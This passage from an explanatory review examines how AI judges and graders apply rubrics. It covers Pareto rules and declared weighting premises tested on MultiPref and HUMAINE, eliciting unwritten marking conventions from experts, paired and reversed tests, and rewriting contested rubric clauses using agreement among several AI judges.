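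Asking people may not produce a single answer. Pan and colleagues looked at 23 conflicts, taken from a set of human ratings, in which four raters agreed about which response each criterion favoured. In 7 of them, raters still chose opposite overall winners. In 4 of those 7, the opposing raters had given identical criterion scores, including the strength of each preference. Experienced markers share a convention for error carried forward that someone can write down, but these raters had no shared convention, so the rubric's author would have to choose one.

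### Declaring the premise and checking it against people

Pan and colleagues recommend keeping three steps separate. An evaluator should first report which winners the rubric supports. If that leaves too many cases open, the evaluator can add a premise, such as equal weights, but should record it and recompute the verdicts. The last step is to check how often the verdicts match those of the intended rater, the person or group whose judgement the judge is supposed to reproduce. *JudgeProfile* (2026) similarly recommends stating which attributes a judge should prioritise and how to resolve trade-offs, because this makes the judge easier to audit.

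The check against people is necessary because a judge can follow the rule and still differ from them. Pan and colleagues asked four reasoning models to score the criteria themselves on the 23 conflicts with agreed human scores, and then apply the Pareto rule. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. All four models followed the rule, but when they named a winner, they had scored the criteria so that one answer dominated, where all four people had seen a conflict.

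The same thing happens when one person's scores replace another's. The ratings come from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses. Four people judged each comparison, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). They compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference.

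Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to these human scores without using an AI judge. When they used a rater's own criterion scores, the verdict contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When they used the average of the other three raters' scores, the verdict contradicted it in 780 cases, or 28.8%. A single other rater's scores did about as badly on a slightly smaller set of cases, so averaging was not the cause.

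The 0.6% figure probably makes the rule look better than it is, because raters gave their criterion scores and overall preference for the same comparison and may have tried to keep them consistent. The much larger figure should still concern anyone using an AI judge, because the judge's scores also come from someone other than the intended rater. Even if the judge applies the rule correctly, its verdicts won't necessarily match that rater's.

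Having the model score the criteria and a program decide the verdict does not improve accuracy much either. In a test on 120 other MultiPref pairs, when GPT-6.1-sol gave both the scores and the verdict, 55 of 153 verdicts disagreed with the human rater. When the model gave only the scores and a program applied the rule, 56 of 153 disagreed. Using a program does provide a clear record of which rule produced each verdict.

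The Pareto rule also leaves cases undecided. Even with raters' own scores, it produced a winner in only 69.5% of the MultiPref judgements that Pan and colleagues used for evaluation.

### The cost of deciding more cases

An evaluator can reduce the number of undecided cases by adding a premise, but the extra verdicts are less reliable. Pan and colleagues measured this on HUMAINE, a much larger collection of human ratings. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in Britain and the United States each chatted with two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, participants chose the better model, or a tie, on four criteria (task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety) and overall.

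On 30,425 of these comparisons, the Pareto rule produced a winner 78.0% of the time. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. If three criteria favour one model and the fourth favours the other, the three together carry at least 60% of the weight and the fourth at most 40%, so the model favoured by the three wins by at least 0.20.

Suppose two criteria favour one model, a third favours the other, and a fourth is tied. The first two could have weights of 20% each and the third 40%, so the smallest difference between the models is zero and the case stays undecided. Exactly equal weights would settle it in favour of the first model.

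The table shows how often the resulting verdicts contradicted participants who had chosen an overall winner. The last row combines several of the study's published counts.

| Type of case | Premise needed to decide it | Comparisons decided so far | Disagreement on these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | Every criterion counts for something | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Three criteria against one | Each weight is between 20% and 40% | 80.5% | 3.9% |
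| Two against one, with one tied | All weights are equal | 87.8% | 13.1% |

Someone who looked only at overall disagreement could miss this increase. With equal weights, disagreement across all decided cases is just 1.9%, because most of them are easy.

A premise can also express a value that participants don't share. Pan and colleagues tried another set of weights that let trust, ethics and safety count for up to 55%, so a model that was worse only on that criterion did not automatically win. This left 238 more comparisons undecided and avoided 14 disagreements. But when participants had chosen an overall winner in those comparisons, about 94% of their choices sided with the other three criteria. A company might have good reason to protect safety anyway, but it should then present the rule as its own policy, not as a prediction of what users prefer.

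Weights can also be inferred from people's choices. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier conflicts and kept only the weights consistent with the rater's overall preferences. No weights fitted two of the raters. Across the group, the inferred weights settled 110 more cases, but 15.1% of the new verdicts contradicted the rater's stated winner. Using up to eight earlier conflicts settled fewer new cases (98) and was no more accurate.

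Such results may mean that fixed weights are too simple. *JudgeProfile* points out that judges may weigh attributes differently for different questions. A student who asks for the cheapest route to campus presumably cares more about cost than one who is late for an exam. Some rules also need more than weights, such as a separate veto if an unsafe answer must always lose.

### When every comparison needs a winner

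Many users of AI judges can't do much with a verdict of "underdetermined". A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot has to release one of them. It could reasonably argue that a judge with a sensible default is more useful than one that declines to answer a fifth of the time.

In the HUMAINE data, Petrova and colleagues found that participants usually chose an overall winner. They declared a tie overall only 10% of the time, compared with 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety.

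There is also a respectable case for equal weights. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that simple formulas with equal weights predict numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, better than expert intuition does. The HUMAINE results also support equal weights, which matched the participant's choice about 87% of the time even on the two-against-one cases.

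This is a good argument for having a default, but not for hiding it. Pan and colleagues' remedy allows equal weights as long as the evaluator declares them. Declaring a default can take only a few lines in the prompt. *J-Zero* (2026), which concerns models that train without outside data, includes a judge prompt that requires "exactly one winner". The prompt ranks a correct final answer first in mathematics and factual accuracy first in explanations, but for creative writing it lists coherence, craft and originality without ranking them.

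A hidden default weighting can determine the whole result. Suppose the company's new chatbot is friendlier and quicker than the old one but less accurate, and the rubric covers these three qualities. With equal weights, the new version wins every comparison two to one. The company may take this 100% win rate as overwhelming evidence, but it reflects a single decision that friendliness and speed together outweigh accuracy. If accuracy had more than half the weight, the new version would lose every time.

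The evidence from Dawes doesn't settle that decision, because a formula that predicts grades can be checked against the grades, but no comparable result shows how much accuracy ought to count. The company could check its default against users' choices, but it would have to decide which users to include. In HUMAINE, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places.

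Equal weights also left 12% of the HUMAINE comparisons undecided because the criteria were tied or evenly split. Whether a default counts as reliable enough can depend on which statistical correction is used. Pan and colleagues required strong evidence, from an earlier batch of comparisons, that a rule's disagreement with people was below 2.5%. Equal weights narrowly failed this requirement under one standard correction for testing several rules at once and passed under another.

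Forcing raters to answer yes or no when both answers seem reasonable can also make it harder to tell which AI judge is best. A rater and a judge might both treat a comment as borderline, but if the rater picks "no" and the judge picks "yes", the standard method counts this as an error by the judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models on rating toxic comments. The standard method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, identifies this as a problem for many rating tasks.

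For some uses, undecided cases can be left out. *ResponseRank*, for example, excludes ties from training and evaluation on MultiPref, which removes about 26% of the annotations. A rater's tie isn't the same as a conflict between criteria, but the example shows that a dataset doesn't need a winner for every pair.

An evaluator that must name a winner can use the default and mark the verdicts that depend on it. In HUMAINE, the two-against-one cases made up 8.3% of the verdicts under equal weights but contained 54% of the disagreements with participants' chosen winners. Sending those cases to a person would focus human review where the default is weakest. A statistical model trained on earlier disagreements found about as many disagreements with the same number of reviews, but the two-against-one rule needs no training data. Pan and colleagues did not measure how many of the verdicts a human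 reviewer would correct.

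## Finding missing rules by questioning experts about disagreements

When an AI grader and an experienced marker give the same answer different marks, asking the marker why may reveal a rule that the rubric omits. Researchers have tried several versions of this method, including one in which a language model writes the questions.

Under the convention from the first section, a paper loses one mark in total for missing units, however many are missing. Suppose an invented physics paper has five calculations worth two marks each. Ana leaves out the unit in all five and Ben in the last four, but all their numbers are correct.

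| Question | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, human mark | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Ana, AI mark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben, human mark | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben, AI mark | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The AI grader is given one answer at a time and takes off a mark for every missing unit, so Ana loses five marks from the AI grader and one from the human.

Someone who checks the human marks one question at a time won't find the rule. On question 4, Ana and Ben wrote the same thing, but the human marker gave Ana two marks and Ben one. That looks like careless marking, but the marker can quickly explain that Ana had already lost a mark for the same mistake on question 2, so she didn't lose another.

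### Questions written by a language model

In *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) describe GradeHITL, a system that asks a grading expert questions about the rubric. They tested it on 1,376 short answers to six questions about teaching mathematics, from a national study of what teachers know. Two experts had marked every answer on a three-point scale, and a third settled their disagreements.

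All the language-model steps use GPT-4o:

1. The grader marks the answers with the current rubric, and the software collects those where its mark differs from the experts'.
2. The model reads the rubric and some marked answers, then writes questions about whatever is unclear. It can ask what a term in the rubric means, what a detail in an answer means, or how fully an answer must meet a requirement.
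3. The software ranks the questions by how confident the grader was in the marks that prompted them. The expert answers those where confidence was lowest, and a language model answers the rest.
4. The software adds each question and its reply to the rubric, marks some answers again, and discards replies that lead to wrong marks.
5. For each batch of wrongly marked answers, a selector picks two of the remaining replies. The model uses them to work out what went wrong and adds explanations and examples to the rubric.
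6. The grader marks again with the revised rubric. The last two steps repeat several times, and the software keeps the versions that agree best with the experts.

The experts' original rubric stays intact, with the new rules in a separate part at the end, so anyone can see what the software added. Li and colleagues ran only one round of questions, to limit the expert's workload.

An expert can give information that a mark doesn't contain. Suppose a rubric asks teachers to "attend to the pupil's thinking", and an answer that only names the pupil's mistake gets the middle mark. For a higher mark, the teacher may have needed to explain why the pupil made the mistake, or to suggest what to do next. More marked answers would separate these two rules only if some teachers had done one and not the other. The expert can say straight away which rule applies, including to answers that nobody has written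 yet. The expert might also say that the mark was a slip, which a system that learns only from marks might treat as a rule.

### How much the expert's replies helped

For each of the six questions, Li and colleagues revised the rubric using 80% of the answers and tested it on the other 20%. The table averages their published results over the questions.

| Method | Correct marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|
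| RoBERTa, trained on marked answers | 61.7% | 0.07 |
| SBERT, trained on marked answers | 67.2% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 62.2% | 0.56 |
| APO | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| GradeOpt | 79.5% | 0.74 |
| GradeHITL, replies picked at random | 79.5% | 0.72 |
| GradeHITL, replies picked by a trained selector | 82.0% | 0.77 |

RoBERTa and SBERT are older and much smaller language models than GPT-4o. In APO and GradeOpt, GPT-4o revises the rubric based on its own grading errors, without asking anyone. GradeHITL adds questions for experts to GradeOpt.

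Revising the rubric without the questions produced most of the improvement. GradeOpt was 17 percentage points more accurate than the plain prompt, and the questions added another 2.5 points. That extra gain is roughly one more correctly marked answer out of the 46 or so tested for each question. QWK rose on four of the six questions, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on the other.

When the software picked replies at random, GradeHITL did no better than GradeOpt on these measures. The gain therefore depended on the selector, which Li and colleagues had trained on the other five questions. It is also unclear how much the expert contributed, because a language model answered some of the questions. Li and colleagues don't report how many the expert answered, and they didn't test GradeHITL with the model answering all of them.

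Ranking questions by confidence could also hide a missing convention. An AI grader that takes a mark off for every missing unit may do so with high confidence every time, which would put its mistakes at the bottom of the list. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (Chen and Wan, 2024) offers some evidence of confident mistakes in physics marking. Chen and Wan had GPT-4o mark each answer five times and took the most common result. When that result differed from both human markers, all five runs had agreed in 15% to 43% of cases, depending on the question and the prompt. The mismatches put to experts should therefore include some where the grader's confidence was high.

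GradeHITL would have another problem with the missing units. It processes the answers to one question at a time, so it would never compare Ana's five answers with each other.

### Explanations for the model

Chen and Wan read the answers that GPT-4o had marked incorrectly and added explanations to the rubric themselves, without having a model write questions. Their data came from three exam questions in an introductory mechanics course, with 77 to 96 answers to each. Each rubric had three yes-or-no items.

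One question was about a ball launched upwards by a spring. One rubric item required an energy equation with both gravitational and elastic energy. Some students left out the elastic energy at the end of the launch because the spring was relaxed by then and the term was zero, and GPT-4o did not give them the item. Other students described the ball's extra height in words or measured height from a different starting point, while GPT-4o checked for the symbols in the rubric.

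Chen and Wan added explanations that covered both patterns. GPT-4o then differed from both human markers on 8 answers (9.6%), down from 18 (21.7%). Chen and Wan measured this on the same answers they had drawn the explanations from, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

Explanations that an instructor had written in advance were less useful. On a question about two colliding boulders, GPT-4o differed from both humans on 29.9% of answers with the instructor's explanations, and on 18.2% when Chen and Wan replaced them with explanations based on its actual errors. An instructor writing in advance has to guess what the model will get wrong, and may steer it toward one wording and away from others.

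The human markers had used the short rubric without any of this. Chen and Wan suggest that people reconstruct the student's reasoning as they read. If a student writes ½mv² = mgh, a physicist assumes the student was thinking about conservation of energy, even if the answer never uses the phrase. A model may rely more on how closely the answer's wording resembles the rubric's.

This is a plausible guess, but the study didn't test it, or whether the explanations would have helped people. The two human markers gave identical verdicts on only 70% to 74% of answers, so they might have benefited too.

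### Inspecting a quarter of the submissions

The University of Ljubljana tried a quicker version in a bioinformatics course with 119 students. Teaching assistants marked 670 written answers, a quarter of the total, across 36 questions. GPT-4o then marked the same answers. The staff looked at the mismatches, reworded the rubrics where they saw a systematic error, and ran the model again.

Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, report that one round often fixed most of the systematic errors. Major changes were rare, and most revisions clarified an ambiguous criterion. They warn that further rounds would overfit the rubric to the quirks of GPT-4o and of these particular answers.

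Their own accuracy figures come from the same 670 answers, so they may be slightly too high. But five of the six models they tested got 85% to 90% of individual criteria right, even though the staff had used only GPT-4o when revising the rubrics, so the revisions evidently worked for other models too.

The prompts also included up to ten answers that the assistants had marked. With the rubric alone, the models were stricter than the assistants, and with the examples alone they were more generous. The examples may have conveyed some leniency that the rubric didn't mention.

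Before rewording anything, someone has to decide whether the rubric is really to blame. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, set out a procedure for this. They work with codebooks, the instructions that social scientists use to sort texts into categories. For each common type of mismatch, a reviewer reads five to ten texts and compares the written rule with both labels:

- If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made a mistake.
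- If the rule clearly supports the model's label, or people labelled similar texts differently, the human labels are at fault.
- If the rule is incomplete or contradictory, but the codebook's existing definitions settle what it should be, the reviewer rewords it.
- If only a new criterion would settle the matter, rewording isn't enough, because someone must first decide what the category should include.

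They reword a rule only when the same clause causes trouble in most of the texts. This guards against rewriting a good rule because of one odd case, but it would fail with Ana and Ben, who gave the same answer to question 4 and got different marks. The procedure would attribute that difference to faulty human labels, so the reviewer needs to ask the marker before drawing that conclusion.

Results from one of the codebooks also show how much human coders depend on unwritten conventions. The codebook covers how politicians claim credit or shift blame after European summits. The original human coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent human coders working from the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The gap is large, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

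### Learning from marked answers alone

In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked from the marks alone, without an expert. They used 17,043 answers to ten short-answer questions from ASAP-SAS, a public dataset.

A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes a rubric from general instructions for writing rubrics, then marks about 100 answers with it. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, compares the results with the human marks, groups the errors by cause and revises the general instructions. The software keeps the revision only if it leads to a rubric that agrees better with human marks on a separate set of answers. The process stops after three failed revisions in a row.

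The revised instructions can't mention the content of any question. For example, they may tell the model to list acceptable synonyms, but not which ones. Any gain must therefore come from better general methods of writing rubrics.

The gains were considerable. When the process started from a one-sentence instruction, the final rubrics had an average QWK of 0.62 on held-out answers. The experts' rubrics that came with the dataset averaged 0.55, and having no rubric at all averaged 0.49. But on four of the ten questions, the expert rubric did worse than no rubric:

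| Question | No rubric | Expert rubric | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.670 |
| 9 | 0.591 | 0.563 | 0.567 |

Question 5 is a tie, and the differences on questions 4 and 9 are small. The expert rubric helped on the other six questions, raising QWK from 0.431 to 0.642 on one of them. So the result doesn't mean that AI graders grade better without rubrics written for people.

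It does suggest such rubrics assume a trained reader. Wang and colleagues point to phrases such as "partially correct" and "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text". The model had these phrases without the agreed examples that show markers what they mean, as with the level descriptions in ELLIPSE.

The comparison is also unequal, because the learned rubrics drew on several hundred marked answers and the expert rubrics on none. A fairer test would show the experts the same errors and let them revise their rubrics. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, so a stronger one might grade better with the original wording.

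Rewriting a rubric to suit a model can also change which answers earn marks. For Question 4, markers judge a student's "critical stance", which is a matter of overall quality. Under two of the three starting instructions, the model had to list key elements and count them. With one of these, rewriting made the elements stricter, and the number of answers that humans scored 1 and the model scored 0 rose from 11 to 82.

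It therefore seems best to keep the human rubric to define what deserves credit, and add working rules for the AI grader underneath it, as GradeHITL does. An expert should check those rules, because markers might reject a rule even if it matches past marks. Even *Rubricon* (2026), which presents an automatic rubric generator, recommends that experts always review the generator's output.

### Asking markers how they decide

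Marking researchers can draw out unwritten rules without starting from an AI grader's mistakes, for example by having examiners think aloud while they mark. Irenka Suto and Jackie Greatorex did this with GCSE examiners and reported in 2008 that the examiners switched between several strategies, such as matching an answer against the mark scheme, scanning for a key detail and evaluating a longer response as a whole. Thinking aloud reveals what examiners look for better than what they let pass, because an examiner who ignores Ana's second missing unit may not mention it.

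Another method is the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s. In a typical version, a marker looks at three pieces of work and says how two of them are alike and different from the third. Repeating this with other sets of three produces a list of the qualities the marker notices. In a study published in 2016, Sue Bloxham and colleagues used a form of this method with 24 experienced university assessors in four subjects. The assessors differed in which qualities they noticed and how much importance they gave them. When assessors differ like this, there may be no shared convention to write down, and the course team has to agree on one.

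Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision interview in the 1980s, partly by talking to fire commanders. The expert goes through a difficult case from memory, and the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at each point and what would have led to a different decision. Marking researchers seem to have made little use of the method, but its "what if" questions are well suited to finding exceptions. For example, the interviewer could ask what mark Ana would have received if she had written the wrong unit, or if the question had told her to include one.

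These interviews take time, and a list of mismatches can help interviewers choose what to discuss. Software may be able to conduct part of the interviews. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes ARCANE, a system that draws out people's preferences through dialogue and turns them into a rubric that can be updated when those preferences change.

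### Recording a rule

People who settle a point in conversation don't always write it down. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers often clarify definitions with each other while coding, and that these informal decisions may never reach the final codebook. A short form can prevent this. Here it is for the missing units, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Take off one mark for the first answer on the paper that is correct except for a missing unit. Take nothing off for later missing units. |
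| Scope | All calculations on Physics Paper 1. |
| Exceptions | Question 6 asks for the unit, so mark it separately. This rule doesn't cover wrong units. |
| Example where a mark is lost | Question 2: "12" instead of "12 m/s", with no earlier missing unit. Give 1 out of 2. |
| Example where no mark is lost | Question 4: "144" instead of "144 J", after a missing unit in question 2. Give 2 out of 2. |
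| Confirmed by | The principal examiner and one team leader, asked separately. |
| Date | 12 June 2026 |

Both example answers deliberately have the right number and no unit, so the difference between them must be the earlier deduction. The grader would learn much less from an example with a wrong number.

Asking two people separately shows whether they share the convention. If the team leader takes a mark off for every missing unit, the principal examiner has to choose a rule before anyone puts it into a prompt. The date matters because a later examiner may change the rule, which would make old marks misleading evidence.

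Research codebooks have similar entries. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives each category a description, criteria for applying it, criteria for excluding a case, and examples. Its OTHER category lets a model report a problem that none of the definitions cover. Giving an AI grader this option could help find the next missing rule. For each change to a codebook, Tai and Li also record the old wording, the reason, the errors it should fix and the effect they expect. Recording the expected effect makes it harder to count an unrelated improvement as a success.

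### When a rule is too broad

The scope is easy to leave out, especially when the missing convention is general leniency. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, six AI graders marked 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. The first prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. With it, the AI graders marked more harshly than the human markers, so the researchers wrote a "liberal" policy that allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but prohibited inferring reasoning that wasn't there.

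The average error per question fell for every grader, including from 2.48 marks to 1.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 2.29 to 1.87 for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking. A couple of sentences had described part of what the human markers were doing.

But the policy did not always improve how the AI graders ranked the students. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's total marks and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, though with 28 students this could be chance. The correlation hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7 or either version of ChatGPT.

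Gemini's results on individual questions suggest that the liberal policy suited some questions better than others. On question 1, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.77. On question 7, it fell from 0.42 to 0.08, and the average error rose slightly. An examiner with these results could ask the human markers whether they had been lenient on question 7 at all, then limit the policy to the questions where they had been. The examiner would need to test the revised policy on fresh scripts. The researchers added the original policy after seeing preliminary marks, and they don't report testing it on a separate set of scripts.

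### Rules that span several answers

The unit rule has a clear scope, but a grader needs the rest of the paper to apply it. If it sees one answer at a time, Ana still loses five marks when it always assumes that no earlier unit was missing, and none when it always assumes that the mark has already been deducted.

One solution is to put the whole paper into a single prompt. The grader can then count the missing units, but one answer may also affect how it marks the next, which exam boards try to prevent in human markers. Chen and Wan sent each answer to the model separately so that it had no memory of the others.

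The other solution keeps the answers separate. The AI grader marks each one as if the unit were present and reports whether it is missing. A short program then works out the deduction:

deduction = the smaller of 1 and the number of missing units

Ana has five missing units and Ben has four, so each loses one mark. This also makes the language model's task easier, since it only has to detect whether a unit is there.

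The discrete mathematics study proposes an audit that compares different students' answers to the same question side by side, which would help to catch inconsistent marking. For the unit rule, the software has to group the answers by student instead.

### Paired answers and reversed rules

The next step is to test whether the AI grader applies the rule. The simplest test uses answers that differ only in the feature the rule concerns. Because this rule covers the whole paper, the test has to use whole papers. A tester can make two copies of a script that has correct units throughout, then delete one unit from the first copy and five from the second.

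A second test reverses the rule, so that the grader is told to take off one mark for every missing unit. Nobody wants this rule, but it shows whether the grader's marks depend on the text of the prompt or program.

| Missing units | Marks lost under the agreed rule | Marks lost under the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two rules, so a test with a single missing unit would show very little. If a grader takes five marks off the last paper under both rules, it is ignoring the instruction. If it takes one mark off under both, it may have learned the convention from its training data. It would then agree with the human markers for now, but it might not change if they adopted a new rule.

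*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a reversal test on health advice. The researchers rewrote criteria to mean the opposite and left the answers alone. The verdicts should have flipped, but did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, and a current one may do much better. Still, given these results, it is worth checking that a judge applies a new clause before relying on it.

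In another version of the test, *Codebook LLMs* (2024) attached each category's name to a different category's definition. Two small models did worse after the swap, which suggests that they had relied partly on the names. One could test a rubric the same way by swapping the headings "good" and "excellent" but not their descriptions.

A reversal that leaves the old rule in part of the prompt can make a good grader look bad, because the instructions conflict and either mark could be defended. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) used a similar swap, and acknowledges that the instructions and some of the definitions still contained the old names.

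Marks also vary a little from run to run, so *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* based its threshold for a real change on how much two identical runs disagreed. The same precaution makes sense for any paired or reversed test.

### Held-out answers

Paired papers are artificial, so the rule also needs a test on real papers that nobody looked at while writing it. Tai and Li chose their revisions using one set of texts and tested them on a separate set, with 1,045 texts for one codebook and 321 for the other. For both codebooks, the revisions reduced the errors they were meant to fix. Only some of the improvements carried over to a second language model.

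A rule that rarely matters needs a larger or more selective sample. If 3% of pupils leave out two or more units, a random set of 50 papers would contain one or two such papers on average, with a 22% chance of containing none (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). It is better to search the held-out papers for those with missing units and include them all, along with some ordinary papers to check that the new rule hasn't affected how those are marked.

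The results should also report the two kinds of error separately. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports how many flawed outputs a rubric catches and how many correct ones it passes. For the unit rule, the equivalent figures are how often the grader deducts a mark for the first missing unit and how often it deducts nothing for a later one. A grader that ignored units would score zero on the first measure and 100% on the second.

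*Rubrics Carry the Standard* compares the old and new rubrics with McNemar's test, which uses only the verdicts that changed. Suppose the unit rule changes the verdict on 12 of 200 held-out papers, so that 10 now match the human mark and 2 no longer do. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The rule has probably helped, but someone should still check the two papers whose verdicts got worse. They might contain wrong units that the grader treated as missing, or an exception that the marker forgot to mention. If the examiner revises the rule because of them, the next version needs to be tested on a new set of held-out papers.

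## Rewriting unclear clauses without human marks

Interviewing experts takes time, and many people who use AI graders have no expert to ask. AI judges are cheap, but a panel of them often disagrees about whether an answer meets a criterion. If they disagree because the wording can be read two ways, a developer could use their verdicts to find the unclear clauses and have a language model rewrite them, without any new human marking.

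*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to rewrite unclear rules without human marks. It uses 56 rules adapted from the constitution, or list of principles, that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, they failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the cases. A model then revised ambiguous rules so that simulated readers with different approaches to interpretation would agree more often, and this made the judgements more consistent. But the study measured success by consistency, so a revised rule could do well even if it no longer meant what its author intended.

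### Five judges and an editor

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the idea against human ratings. Their procedure works as follows:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five AI judges read a fifth of the answers. For each clause, they return pass, fail or not applicable, with a short reason.
3. Software calculates how often two judges give different verdicts on each clause. Five judges make ten pairs. If three judges pass an answer and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.
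4. The software selects the most contested clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half of them.
5. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, using the answers that split the judges and the judges' reasons. If all five judges passed some answers and failed others, the software adds up to two pairs of these as examples.
6. The judges score the remaining answers with the revised rubric.

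The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Under the original plan, simple programs would also have checked some clauses, for example by detecting repeated phrases, but the editor found none of the 75 clauses suitable.

Adding examples to almost any clause may make judges agree more. Han and Kim therefore made a control version of each rubric, in which the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those the software had not selected. If contested clauses matter, rewriting them should raise agreement more than rewriting the others.

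They used three datasets that already had human ratings:

- The SummEval sample has 400 summaries of 25 news articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- The HealthBench sample has 1,000 chatbot answers from medical conversations. Physicians judged whether each answer met a criterion.
- USR Topical-Chat has 360 replies from conversations based on supplied facts. Three people rated each reply on six qualities, such as how natural and engaging it was.

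Han and Kim fixed four hypotheses before the main test. The first was about whether the revised rubric changes agreement among the judges, and the second was about whether it changes their agreement with humans. The third compared the judges' agreement under the revised and control rubrics. Testing these three on each dataset gives nine comparisons. The fourth was exploratory and compared the three Claude judges with three small judges from different companies.

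They also decided in advance that a change in Krippendorff's alpha would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. They set no minimum size for changes in human agreement.

### More agreement among judges, but not with experts

The table gives the nine differences with their 95% intervals. Because the rating scales differ, the measure of human agreement is a rank correlation for SummEval (Kendall's tau) and USR (Spearman's rho), and an average of two F1 scores for HealthBench.

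| Dataset | Judges with each other, revised minus original | Judges with humans, revised minus original | Judges with each other, revised minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

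On SummEval, the judges' alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The control edits had almost no effect, so the disagreement had pointed to clauses where the wording mattered. The judges' agreement with the experts did not change detectably.

Despite that result, the edits may have slightly raised or lowered agreement with experts, though a large improvement is unlikely. Kendall's tau compares how two sets of ratings order every pair of summaries. The original value of about 0.50 means that, ignoring ties, the judges and experts put about 75% of pairs in the same order. The interval for the change runs from about two percentage points worse to one point better. Han and Kim did not run an equivalence test, which would have checked whether the change was too small to matter.

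On HealthBench, human agreement fell with the revised rubric, but chance remains a reasonable explanation. The whole interval for the change is below zero. However, nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁹), and the p-value corrected for this was 0.155. The interval for agreement among judges excludes a gain of 0.05 across the dataset. The effect could still be larger on the criteria that changed, since the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34, and these covered 15% of the test cases.

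The USR interval suggests a small gain in agreement among judges, but the gain was smaller than the 0.05 threshold and was not significant after the correction (p = 0.070).

On all three datasets, human agreement was slightly higher with the control rubric than with the revised one. The difference was 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. All three intervals include zero, though barely on SummEval. This is weak evidence that the edits that make judges agree differ from those that bring them closer to people.

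Splitting the rubric into clauses may explain part of the SummEval result. Tau was 0.501 with the original rubric, 0.480 after the split and 0.494 after the editor rewrote the contested clauses. Rewriting may therefore have recovered some of the drop, but differences this small could also be noise.

The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, so the edits might have suited those judges especially well. This can't explain the whole gain on SummEval, because agreement (weighted kappa) among the three small judges from different companies also rose from 0.578 to 0.654.

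### Why consensus can settle on the wrong reading

Suppose a rubric requires a summary to leave out unimportant details, and a summary gives the exact date of a meeting. Three judges accept the date and two don't. The human experts had accepted dates. The editor can settle the question either way:

| Clause | Judges that pass the summary | Pairs of judges that agree | Judges that match the experts |
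|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| "Exact dates are acceptable" | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| "Exact dates are unimportant" | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

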